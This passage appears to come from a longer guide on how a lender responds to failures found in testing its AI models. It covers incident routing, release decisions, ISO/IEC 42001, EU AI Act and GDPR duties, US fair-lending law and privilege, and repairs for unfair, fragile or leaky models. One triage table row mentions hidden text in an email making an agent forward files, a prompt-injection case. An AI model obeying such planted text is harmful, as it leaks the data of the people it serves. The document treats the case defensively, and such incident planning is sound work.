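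Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems and interviewed six experts. One system tagged business documents for a large company, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. Through the interviews, they found problems that they would have missed by only testing the model. The company had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and one of the tool's designers called it "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know what effect the model had on people but had no way to find out.

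The experts thought the framework was comprehensive and easy to learn, though one called it too high-level, and some people without technical training struggled with the questions. Another expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. The study is encouraging evidence that the interviews find problems, but the researchers applied their own method. They did not collect the data or performance results of either system, so they tested the half of the framework that examines how people worked but not the half that examines what they produced. They also didn't follow the systems to see whether anything improved.

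### Who gets which failure

Microsoft has written 13 playbooks for AI incidents, which its security, product and legal teams share. A smaller organisation can start with a table. The lender's might look like this:

| Failure | Who gets it first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives wrong opening hours | Engineers alone | Nobody loses money or rights |
| Score falls when income rises, in an unreleased version | Engineers alone | The model has not yet affected any applicant |
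| Approval rate for women is too low | Engineers and lawyers | The fault may be unlawful, and so may some corrections |
| Chatbot quotes an interest rate that is too low | Engineers and lawyers | Customers may have relied on it |
| A retired version wrongly refused applicants | Lawyers at once | There is no model to correct, but the lender may owe people something |
| Hidden text in an email makes an agent forward files | Security, then engineers | Someone may already be using the attack |
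| Chatbot shows a customer someone else's balance | Security and the privacy officer, then lawyers | Personal data have reached the wrong person |
| Membership inference exceeds the pass mark | Privacy officer and engineers | The model may expose people in the training data |

The order matters because each group can spoil the work of the others. If the engineers start by retraining the model, they may overwrite the version and the logs that the lawyers need to find out whom it harmed. If the lawyers spend two weeks on an opinion before anyone tells the engineers, the model keeps harming applicants during that time. If a tester describes a working attack in a register that the whole company can read, many more people will know how to carry it out. Some legal deadlines also start when an organisation learns of a leak, so any delay in telling the privacy officer leaves less time to meet them.

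For the leaked balance, the lender should first switch off the chatbot's access to accounts, then copy the logs and the faulty version, and tell the privacy officer the same day. The engineers should not change anything until these steps are done. When a failure fits two rows, it should go to both sets of people, since an unnecessary email to a lawyer does far less harm than a missed deadline.

### Block, limit or accept

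Once the testers have confirmed and graded a failure, the lender can block the release, release the model with limits, or release it under a risk acceptance.

Before the lender decides whether to block a new credit model over a critical finding, the testers should run the same test on the current version. If the current version has an approval ratio of 0.70 and the new one has 0.75, blocking the new one leaves women worse off until the engineers finish the fix.

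Limits work best when they match the evidence. In May 2026 Microsoft released Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, only to selected US adults because its pre-release research had covered people like them. When Microsoft found that one of its image models could add children to pictures without an explicit request, it made the filter stricter and accepted that this would block some harmless pictures. A limit can also create a new problem, so the testers should test the model and its limits together. For example, if the lender sends part-time workers' applications to human loan officers, those applicants, many of them women, may wait longer for an answer.

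A risk acceptance should state the finding, the reason for going ahead, who may be harmed and how the lender will protect them in the meantime. It also needs an expiry date and the name of a manager senior enough to stop the release. At the lender's volume, a three-month acceptance of the fairness failure means about 195 fewer loans to women than the pass rule requires, and the manager should see that number before signing. The model should go out of use on the expiry date unless someone more senior renews the acceptance. Without an expiry date, nobody has a reason to reopen a temporary exception, so it can last as long as the model.

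### Should managers or testers have the last word?

The main argument for letting business managers decide is that testers see only the failure, while managers also see the customers waiting for the product and the faults of the version it will replace. But managers gain from an early launch, and refused applicants bear the harm. The lender can reduce this conflict of interest by requiring a signature from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

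Managers are also accountable for the product. If testers can veto a release, the model team may leave quality to them and blame them for delays. The lender can reduce this risk by counting failed tests against the model team, which gives the team a reason to find faults before the testers do.

The argument for letting testers veto a release is that managers under pressure will nearly always find a reason to go ahead, and a series of reasonable exceptions can lead to nobody following the requirement. The argument against is that testers have the opposite bias, since people will blame them for a harmful release but seldom for delaying a useful product. Managers will also argue for a lower grade if a veto prevents them from overruling a critical one.

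A second argument for a veto is that managers have no right to accept some harms, such as exposing customers' bank details to strangers. A veto is right in these cases, but it need not depend on a tester's judgement. Testers can simply enforce hard gates, which allow no failures, provided they have the standing to do so. A manager should decide everything else, with the testers' objection attached to the risk acceptance and a copy sent to the board's risk committee.

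### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. The standard defines a "nonconformity" as a failure to meet a requirement, including one the organisation has set for itself, so the lender's failed fairness test would count.

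The organisation must control and correct the nonconformity and deal with its consequences. It must review what happened, find the cause, and check whether similar problems exist or could occur elsewhere. It must then take any action needed to stop the problem recurring, review whether the action worked, and change its management system if necessary. It must also keep records of the problem, the actions and their results. For the lender, checking for similar problems means running the fairness test on its other lending models and on earlier versions of this one. Senior managers must also review trends in nonconformities at planned intervals, so a recurring fault should reach them.

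The standard does not require a model to stay out of use until it passes. If a system misses its criteria, the guidance says the organisation should reconsider or manage the deficiencies in the intended use, the performance requirements and the effects on people. An organisation could therefore respond to a failure by changing the requirement. The guidance also recommends release criteria, which can include passing tests and obtaining managers' signatures, but the organisation chooses the criteria. Designated managers must approve the acceptance of any remaining risk, though the clause does not require an expiry date.

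CEN, a European standards body, approved the same text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), as a European standard in March 2026. National standards bodies had until September to adopt it. A certificate under the standard is reasonable evidence that a company has a procedure for handling failures. A customer can learn more about how the company uses that procedure by asking how many risk acceptances are open, who signed them and how many are past their expiry date.

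## What the legal team does with a failure

The lender's lawyers must answer five questions about a finding: whether the model breaks a law, whether the lender must stop using it, whom the lender must tell and by when, which records to keep, and who may read the report. The answers depend on the country, so suppose the lender operates in both the European Union and the United States. The table gives initial answers for two findings. The credit model approves women at 0.75 times the rate for men, and the chatbot repeats a real customer's letter from its training data.

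| Question | Too few women approved | Chatbot repeats a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Does it break a law? | Not while the version is unreleased. If the version in use has the same gap, it depends on whether the lender can justify it. | Possibly even before release, if the lender had no right to train on the letters. |
| Must use stop? | The lender may have to correct or withdraw a released version. | Yes, for as long as outsiders could obtain the letter. |
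| Whom must the lender tell? | From December 2027, an EU authority within 15 days, if a released version discriminated unlawfully. | The data protection authority within 72 hours, if the letter reached someone who should not have it. |
| What must it keep? | Both versions of the model, the test data and the applications. | The faulty version, the prompts and the chatbot's logs. |
| Who may read the report? | Engineers get the facts, and fewer people get the legal opinion. | The same, with the customer's details removed. |

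The lawyers should deal with the records first, because nobody can undo a deletion. Regulation B, the US federal rule on equal credit, requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, and longer if they learn of an investigation or a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years. But EU data protection law limits how long a company may hold personal data, so the lawyers should list the records they need rather than keep everything.

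### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The lender both built and uses the credit model, so it has the duties of a provider and of a deployer, the Act's word for a user. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as this one and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products as safety components.

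Orrick adds that the high-risk rules will cover a stand-alone system already on the market by the first date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Redesigning an old credit model to correct a fault might count as a substantial modification and so bring the model under the new rules. The lawyers should warn the managers about this early, or it may become an unspoken reason to leave the fault alone.

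Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, a written set of policies and procedures for keeping the AI system lawful. The policies and procedures must cover which tests staff run before, during and after development, and how often. They must also cover risk management, monitoring after release, incident reports, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers. Banks and similar institutions can meet much of Article 17 by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

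Article 20 applies once the system is on the market or in use. A provider with reason to think its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell distributors and, where relevant, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes at once and inform the national authority that enforces the Act.

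A system conforms if it meets the Act's requirements, whether or not it meets the lender's pass mark. A ratio of 0.75 breaks the lender's rule, but the lawyers still have to decide whether it shows a breach of the Act, such as a failure to look for and reduce bias in the training data.

Article 73 covers serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider then has to take these steps:

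1. Report to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest date is 15 days after it became aware of the incident, ten days if someone died, and two days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.
2. Send an incomplete report if it does not yet have all the facts, and complete it later. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, points out that the Act expressly allows this.
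3. Investigate, assess the risk and correct the system. Before informing the authority, it must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause.

For the credit model, the relevant result is a breach of fundamental rights. EU law prohibits indirect sex discrimination in services, which occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law need to report only incidents that breach fundamental rights. Discrimination may therefore be the only fault in a credit model that a regulated lender has to report under Article 73.

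### Faults found before anyone is harmed

A failed test of an unreleased version triggers neither Article 20 nor Article 73, because the system is not in use and has harmed nobody. Under Article 17, the lender must still follow its own procedure for dealing with the failure.

The legal position changes if the version in use has the same fault. Article 20 applies once there is reason to think that the system does not conform, even if nobody has been harmed, so a test result can be enough. Article 73 applies only if there has been harm, but a credit model in daily use has probably already refused some of the women affected. The lawyers should therefore first ask for the failed test to be run on the current version. If the lender delays this, it will find it hard to argue later that it had no reason to suspect a problem.

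### When memorisation is a personal data breach

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security breach that leads to the loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A company has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, so the lawyers should check which version of the rule is in force.

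If the testers extract a customer's letter from the chatbot before release and were authorised to see the training letters, there is ordinarily no breach, because nobody has gained unauthorised access. If the chatbot is already in use and its logs show that another customer received the letter, there is a breach and the 72-hour notification period has started.

The difficult case is a released chatbot that could have revealed the letter but may never have done so. The weakness alone is not a disclosure, so the lawyers should have someone search the logs for the memorised text at once. Data protection authorities treat a company as aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, which leaves time for only a short investigation. If the lender has already deleted the logs, it cannot rule out a disclosure, so it has to judge how likely one was from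 how easily the testers obtained the letter, and write down its reasoning.

Copies of the model need the same check. If the lender gave a copy to a supplier and the model contains the letter, the supplier may hold personal data that it had no right to receive. Even if there was no breach, the lender has to show that it may lawfully keep the letter in the model.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

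US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race, including by deliberately using a stand-in for that characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral policy that disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

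A disparate impact claim usually has three steps. First, the applicants show that a particular practice causes the gap. The lender then has to show that the practice meets a legitimate business need. Even then, the applicants can win if the lender could have met that need about as well with a less discriminatory alternative.

The testers' work is relevant to all three steps. They found that the credit model refuses many women who work part-time and have had a career break, and this finding identifies the practice. Suppose a version without the career-break input raises the approval rate for women from 45% to 51%, and the share of borrowers who default from 10% to 10.1%. The lender would struggle to show that it needs the input. If the default rate rose to 14% instead, the lender's justification would be much stronger.

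### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. For almost 50 years, the regulation recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, published a rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that removed the test and provides that it does not apply under ECOA. The rule took effect on 21 July. Lenders are still liable for neutral criteria that they design or apply as proxies with intent to favour or disfavour a group.

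The CFPB bases its case on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race. ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic and has no wording about effects. The CFPB also argues that the earlier rule relied on congressional committee reports on the bill rather than on the statute itself.

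The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It argues that the Supreme Court used the same words, "on the basis of", in its founding decision on disparate impact in 1971, and that Congress had that decision in mind when it extended ECOA five years later. The Court has also allowed disparate impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act that has no language about effects. The CFPB answers that a nearby exemption for property appraisers makes sense only if that section covers disparate impact, and that ECOA has no equivalent exemption.

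The Supreme Court has not decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, with little discussion, and two have assumed so without deciding. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a judge could reject the CFPB's. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. On 29 October, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association had filed a second lawsuit.

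Disparate impact liability also remains under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and, as NCLC points out, loans to improve or maintain a home. A personal loan for a new roof could therefore fall under it, even if the same lender's car loan does not. Every state except Mississippi has a law on credit discrimination, and some of these laws cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law may prohibit credit decisions with a disparate impact, and Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May 2026.

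The lender should therefore keep its fairness tests, but the lawyers now have to ask where each applicant lives and what the loan is for. The CFPB offers little help on method. Lenders asked it to confirm that they could continue estimating applicants' race from other data to check their own compliance, but it declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

### Using sex or race to repair a model

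Some ways of closing the gap, most obviously a lower cut-off for women, would themselves be disparate treatment. Regulation B also prohibits giving the credit model each applicant's sex to correct its errors. Age is the only protected characteristic that a credit scoring system may use as a variable, and the system may not count old age against an applicant.

Lawyers disagree more about using data on people's sex only during development. Suppose the engineers train ten models, the testers measure the gap in each, and the managers release the one with the smallest gap among those that predict repayment well. The chosen model does not use anyone's sex as an input and applies the same rule to everybody.

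The objection is that the managers chose the model because of its effect on women, and that it may refuse some men whom another model would have approved. The CFPB made a related argument against disparate impact as a whole. It said that fear of liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race or sex, and that this raises constitutional concerns when the law creates the pressure.

Others argue that no applicant is treated differently because of their own sex, and that checking a model for unfair effects is part of building a good one. Several commenters on the CFPB's proposal added that credit is not zero-sum and that disparate impact law does not require lenders to prefer anyone.

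Both sides can find support in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a Supreme Court case on employment. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone. Choosing among models before any applicant has been scored looks more like designing the exam than discarding its results.

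The 2026 rule makes it harder in one respect for a lender to justify correcting its model. If ECOA does not cover disparate impact, the lender can no longer say it made the change to avoid liability under that Act, and has to rely on state law or the Fair Housing Act. The safest correction is one the lender can justify without mentioning sex. For example, if career breaks predict default poorly among part-time workers, the engineers can remove or replace that input on the grounds that it makes the model less accurate. In the EU, Article 4a expressly allows some use of sensitive data to correct bias, but anti-discrimination law still limits the correction itself.

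### Attorney-client privilege and the engineers

Privilege is a right to withhold a document from an opponent or an investigator. In the US, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because litigation is expected. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the lender can withhold a lawyer's opinion about the approval gap but not the approval rates themselves.

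Copying a lawyer into an email about a routine test does not make the test privileged. Capital One tried to withhold a report on its 2019 data breach that it had commissioned from a security firm through outside lawyers. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020, because the firm would have written much the same report without litigation. About 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant had also received it. An assurance team that tests every release would have the same difficulty withholding its reports, because it writes them for business reasons.

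A company can strengthen its claim by having lawyers commission a special investigation and restricting who reads the result. That restriction slows the repair if the engineers have to rediscover the problem involving part-time work and career breaks. For each month of delay, women receive about 65 fewer loans than the pass rule requires.

The lender should therefore give the engineers the test report. The testers should write it assuming that a court may read it. The lawyers' opinion on liability is a separate document and should go only to the few people who need it to make a decision. The lender should take extra care with staff in the EU, because the European Commission's competition investigators do not have to treat advice from a company's own lawyers as privileged.

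### The self-test privilege

Regulation B gives a separate privilege to lenders that test themselves. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* sets out the conditions. The test must be voluntary, its specific purpose must be to check compliance with ECOA, and it must produce information that the lender could not get from its loan or application files. The 2026 rule reworded one clause on who may not use the results, but did not change these conditions.

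The lender's main fairness test does not qualify for the privilege. It compares approval rates in real applications, and the official commentary states that a statistical analysis of existing loan files is not privileged. Matched pairs of invented applicants are more likely to qualify, since the commentary gives them as an example. But that example involves people who pose as customers, so it is less certain that the privilege covers invented records fed straight into a model.

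If the results show that a violation is more likely than not, the lender can claim the privilege only if it also takes action that is reasonably likely to remedy the cause and the effect. It needs at least a plan and a way of showing progress before it can make the claim. It may have to offer credit or compensation to any real applicant whom the test identifies as a victim, but it does not have to search old files for others. Taking these steps is not an admission of a violation.

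A lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily gives any part of the results to an applicant, an agency or the public, or uses them in its defence. It keeps the privilege if it shares them with an outside auditor or consultant who works for it on compliance. The results can still be used to set the penalty or remedy once a court has found a violation or the lender has admitted one.

The privilege does not apply to lawsuits brought only under state law, and many disparate impact claims will now have to be brought that way. If the CFPB is right that ECOA covers only disparate treatment, a test designed to find disparate impact may not count as a check of ECOA compliance. A matched-pair test is more likely to qualify because it looks for different treatment of otherwise identical people.

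### The incentive not to test

If the lender records the fairness failure, does nothing, and is sued two years later, the report shows that its managers knew. When a court sets punitive damages under ECOA, it considers how far the violation was intentional, and courts have awarded such damages for reckless disregard of the law. A competitor that never ran the test has no such report, so a cautious lawyer may be tempted to advise against testing.

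Knowing that a practice harms a group does not always prove intent to discriminate. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about preferences for military veterans, the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination requires a government to have acted because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. But if a lender learns that the career-break input mainly excludes women and keeps using it without a business reason, a jury has grounds to suspect the lender's motive.

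Ignorance protects a company only where liability depends on what it knew or intended. It is no defence to a disparate impact claim, and it does not reduce the harm. By removing disparate impact from Regulation B, the CFPB has therefore strengthened the incentive not to test, at least for loans that only ECOA covers.

A lender loses business whenever it refuses an applicant who would have repaid, so an industry group was partly right when it told the CFPB that lenders already have every reason to identify policies that keep them from making good loans. But without testing, a lender may not notice the loss.

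### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Investigators can obtain records of failures even when nobody has sued. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to a source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make executives testify. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

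Deception cases depend on the difference between a company's claims and the truth, and an investigator who has both the advertisements and the incident records can compare them. If the lender's website promises that its chatbot never reveals customers' information, that promise becomes a legal risk as soon as the testers confirm that the chatbot has failed a privacy test. The lawyers should therefore check each serious finding against the company's public statements and have someone correct any that are no longer true.

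The demands could make other companies more reluctant to write failures down. They also make it riskier to have no records, because a company that advertises safety needs evidence for the claim. A company must stop deleting relevant documents once it receives a demand or expects one.

### Ways to make testing safer for the company

One remedy is to widen the self-test privilege to include statistical analysis, which would protect the tests that assurance teams run. When the Federal Reserve proposed the privilege in 1997, BankersOnline complained that the narrow definition covered little more than mystery shopping and left compliance audits unprotected. The Federal Reserve asked whether a broader definition would encourage lenders to correct themselves or keep necessary information from enforcement agencies. The concern about enforcement is serious because refused applicants cannot run these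 analyses themselves.

Another remedy is to make testing compulsory, as Article 17 will in the EU, so that a company cannot avoid learning about failures by not testing. The company may still choose easy tests, and in the US a test that a government requires does not qualify for the self-test privilege.

Regulators can also reduce penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own failures. Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to consider whether a company notified them of an infringement and what it did to limit the harm. Lower penalties are a better basis for policy than secrecy because they reward the correction and leave the evidence available to the people affected. They work best alongside a duty to test, since a company that expects never to be caught gains little from a lower penalty.

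Without waiting for any of these changes, the lender's lawyers can insist that every finding leads to a dated decision, either to plan a correction or to accept the risk. The record of that decision still proves that the lender knew about the fault, but it also shows how the lender responded.

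## Correcting the model and testing the update

The lender's testers traced the credit model's fairness failure to women who work part-time and have taken a career break, but the engineers can't choose a repair until they know why the model treats these applicants badly.

### Finding the cause

The fault could lie in the training data, the labels, a variable, the training objective, the cut-off or the product around the model. The table shows how each possibility applies to the career break.

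| Where the fault lies | How it could produce this gap | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Few past borrowers had taken a break, and several of them happened to default | Retrain with more such borrowers and see if the gap narrows | Collect more records |
| Labels | Staff recorded payments postponed for parental leave as defaults | Reread a sample of the defaults | Correct the labels and retrain |
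| Variable | Career breaks say little about repayment but a lot about sex | Retrain without the variable | Remove or replace it |
| Training objective | The model predicts any late payment, but the lender loses money only on unpaid loans | Compare late payers with people who never paid | Train the model to predict unpaid loans |
| Cut-off | Many women score just below it | Count the applicants close to it | Move it for everyone |
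| Product | The application form turns a career break into "unemployed" | Compare the forms with what applicants told staff | Correct the form |

The engineers can shorten this list by looking at past borrowers who worked part-time after a career break. If the model gives 400 such borrowers an average 78% chance of repaying, but 88% repaid, its estimates for them are too low, and the engineers should look first for faulty labels, sparse data or a fault in the form. If 78% repaid, the career break is useful information about risk, and removing it would make the model less accurate. Like any repayment data, this is weak evidence about the applicants the lender refused.

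A repair for the wrong cause can hide the fault. If the form collects false information, removing the variable narrows the gap in this model, but the lender's other models still receive that information. If the labels are wrong, collecting more records adds more wrong labels.

### Repairs for an unfair model

The simplest repair is to remove one variable at a time, retrain the model, and compare the gap and the accuracy. This was the main method lenders described to Black and colleagues. A model with 40 inputs needs 40 retrainings, which take little computing for a credit model, and the result is easy to explain to a court. But the method can miss information that two variables share. If the model also receives the number of months in the current job, it can use that to infer many career breaks, so removing either variable alone may change little. Trying every pair takes 780 retrainings,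 and trying every combination takes more than a trillion. Relman Colfax therefore used mathematical optimisation to search the combinations when it monitored Upstart's model, and also adjusted the settings that control training.

Reweighting changes how much each past borrower counts in training. A common formula is:

weight = (share of borrowers in the group × share of borrowers with the outcome) ÷ share of borrowers with both

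Suppose 30% of past borrowers are women, 80% of all borrowers repaid, and women who repaid make up 21% of all borrowers. If sex and repayment were unrelated, women who repaid would make up 24%, so each of them gets a training weight of 24 ÷ 21, or 1.14. Women who defaulted make up 9% instead of the expected 6%, so each gets a weight of 0.67. The model then learns as if women and men had repaid equally often. This adjustment is right if bad labels created the difference, but if the difference is real, the model will underestimate the risk of lending to women.

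In constrained training, the engineers change what the model tries to minimise:

prediction error + λ × gap in approval rates

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A higher λ narrows the gap but usually increases the error, so the managers have to decide how much error to accept. In adversarial debiasing, a related method, a second model detects disparities in the first and provides feedback to reduce them. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart planned to use this method only when an approval ratio fell below 0.80, because of the method's operating costs. The monitor wanted Upstart to use it below 0.90. Reweighting and constrained training both need data on applicants' sex during development, so the lawyers should review them before the engineers start.

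The lender could also lower the cut-off for everyone. If the scores of women and men follow bell curves with the same spread, approving 70% of men would mean approving about 56% of women, which would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.80. But the lender would approve about 310 more of the 3,000 applicants in the test, all of whom it now considers too risky.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

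Training involves chance, for example in the order of the training records, so two runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that disagree about particular applicants. Engineers can therefore look for a less discriminatory alternative by training many models and, among those that are accurate enough, choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) measured how well such a search works. They trained 10,000 models of each type, repeatedly drew up to 100 at random, picked the one with the smallest gap on one held-out dataset and measured it again on another. When the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the chosen random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, had a gap 0.6 to 1 percentage point narrower than average and was over a point more accurate.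 Among single decision trees, the gap narrowed by 4.5 points with no significant loss of accuracy. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search brought no significant improvement.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases, so companies should make reasonable efforts to find one. The German result shows that a good-faith search can fail, but it doesn't refute this claim, since a different kind of search might have succeeded. Engineers can start with little effort by comparing a few different types of model, which *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls a horizontal search and demonstrates on mortgage lending. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024)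 presents a way to verify whether a less discriminatory model exists. Laufer and colleagues note that the method works on linear models and a fixed dataset.

Critics of such searches object that they could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat this as a question of when to stop. An engineer should stop once:

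expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ cost of training a model ÷ value of reducing the gap by one unit

If training a model costs $200 and the lender values each percentage point cut from the gap at $10,000, the lender should stop training when another model would narrow the gap by less than 0.02 points on average. The expected reduction is unknown, so the method calculates an upper limit for it from the models trained so far. This limit stays valid even if engineers check it after every model. In tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. A lender could show this calculation to a court, but it covers only repeated training by one procedure, so different variables or better data might still narrow the gap.

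### How much accuracy a fairer model may lose

The lender's engineers choose a version without the career-break variable. It approves 51% of women, up from 45%, and still approves 60% of men. But it ranks borrowers by risk less accurately. Its AUC, the chance that a borrower who repaid scored higher than one who defaulted, falls from 0.780 to 0.772.

The lender's loss of accuracy is about 1%, but the head of lending may refuse any loss. An interviewee told Black and colleagues about modellers who treated a change in the sixth decimal place of AUC as meaningful, while some firms searched for alternatives within 1% or 2% of the original model's performance.

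Relman Colfax used the uncertainty in the original model's accuracy to decide how much less accurate an alternative model could be. Upstart measures accuracy by splitting its data into parts, then repeatedly training on all but one and testing on the one left out. The result varies from part to part, so the average has a standard error. Relman Colfax would accept an alternative whose average error was within one standard error of the original's. It reasoned that a company that releases a model knowing its accuracy is uncertain has already accepted results in that range.

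Upstart preferred to test both models on the same parts and measure the difference. The two methods can give different results for the lender's model. Suppose the original's AUC of 0.780 has a standard error of 0.010. The alternative's AUC of 0.772 is within the range of 0.770 to 0.790, so it is acceptable under Relman Colfax's method. But if its AUC is between 0.006 and 0.010 lower on every part, Upstart's comparison shows that it is reliably less accurate.

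Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether a model is less accurate, but it can't show whether the loss matters. Engineers build the original model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so nearly every alternative will score slightly worse, and a company that tolerates no loss will rarely adopt one. The weakness of Relman Colfax's range is that it narrows as a company does more testing. The range was ten points of Upstart's error measure with five parts but would have been about five points with fifteen parts, so a company that tests less can accept a larger loss.

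The lender should measure the difference directly and compare it with a tolerance set in advance. A sensible tolerance is the loss of accuracy the lender already accepts from an ageing model before retraining it. Some of Black and colleagues' interviewees thought it unjust that firms let models deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% over time but refused a similar loss to reduce discrimination.

Relman Colfax also estimated how two alternative models would have affected lending and profit. The first was 4.8 points less accurate, inside its range. Applicants would have accepted 3.7% more loans, but the expected profit of Upstart's lenders and investors would have fallen by 3.6%. The second would have raised the approval ratio for every group to at least 0.90, but it was 15.3 points less accurate and would have cut expected profit by 12.2%. These estimates assume that the original model predicts risk perfectly,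 which it does not.

A loss of accuracy measured in development may also shrink once the model is in use. In another experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the period of the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. The evidence is modest because Relman Colfax used a simpler model than Upstart's and had chosen the fairer model's variables with the help of later data.

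Relman Colfax would also reject an alternative model that, for another group, created a significant gap, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk much less accurately. The lender should therefore check that its correction for women does not harm an ethnic or age group.

### The lender's retest

The new version's ratio of approval rates is 0.51 ÷ 0.60 = 0.85, above the pass mark of 0.80. The testers use applications that were not used to find or correct the fault. The table shows the result under each pass rule if the approval rates stay the same.

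| Fresh sample | 95% interval | Score at least 0.80 | Whole interval above 0.80 | Fail only if whole interval is below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 men, 1,000 women | 0.79 to 0.91 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 4,000 men, 2,000 women | 0.81 to 0.89 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The lender uses the strictest rule, so the result from the smaller sample keeps the finding open even though the model has improved. The model approves 510 of the 1,000 women, five fewer than it needs to pass.

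The testers should choose the larger sample before they start. If they test 3,000 applicants, fail the model, then add another 3,000 and test again, they give it two chances to pass. Even the larger sample might not be enough. If the true ratio is 0.85, the model has about a 39% chance of passing with the smaller sample and 66% with the larger. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the testers need about 5,500 men and 2,800 women. The lender has plenty of applications, so it should use at least that many.

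### Repairs for a fragile model

If the credit model changes its decision when someone abbreviates an employer's name, the engineers can add abbreviated copies of past applications to the training data. Training then takes longer, and the extra data protects mainly against the changes the engineers thought to include. It may take less work to change the product, for example by adding a table that converts every spelling of an employer's name to a standard form before the application reaches the model.

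Adversarial training is a stronger repair. At each step, an attack looks for the most damaging change to each record within the limit ε, and the model learns from the altered record. The engineers minimise:

average over all records x of [the largest loss at any point within distance ε of x]

Training against an attack that takes ten steps requires about eleven times as much computation. The model may also become less accurate on ordinary inputs, as the image models did. The lender might accept these drawbacks to stop brokers from trying one job title after another, but they would outweigh the benefit of correcting typing errors.

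If the score falls when an applicant's income rises, the engineers can restrict training to models in which the score never falls as income rises. This removes the fault for every applicant, including those the testers never checked, whereas adding training data only makes the fault rarer.

### Repairs for a model that leaks

If the chatbot repeats a customer's letter, the engineers should first look for copies of it in the training data, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. Removing duplicates takes little effort, but the search has to find copies with small differences, such as a new email header, and the chatbot may still memorise the remaining copy. The engineers could also retrain it with differential privacy, though this would make it somewhat less accurate.

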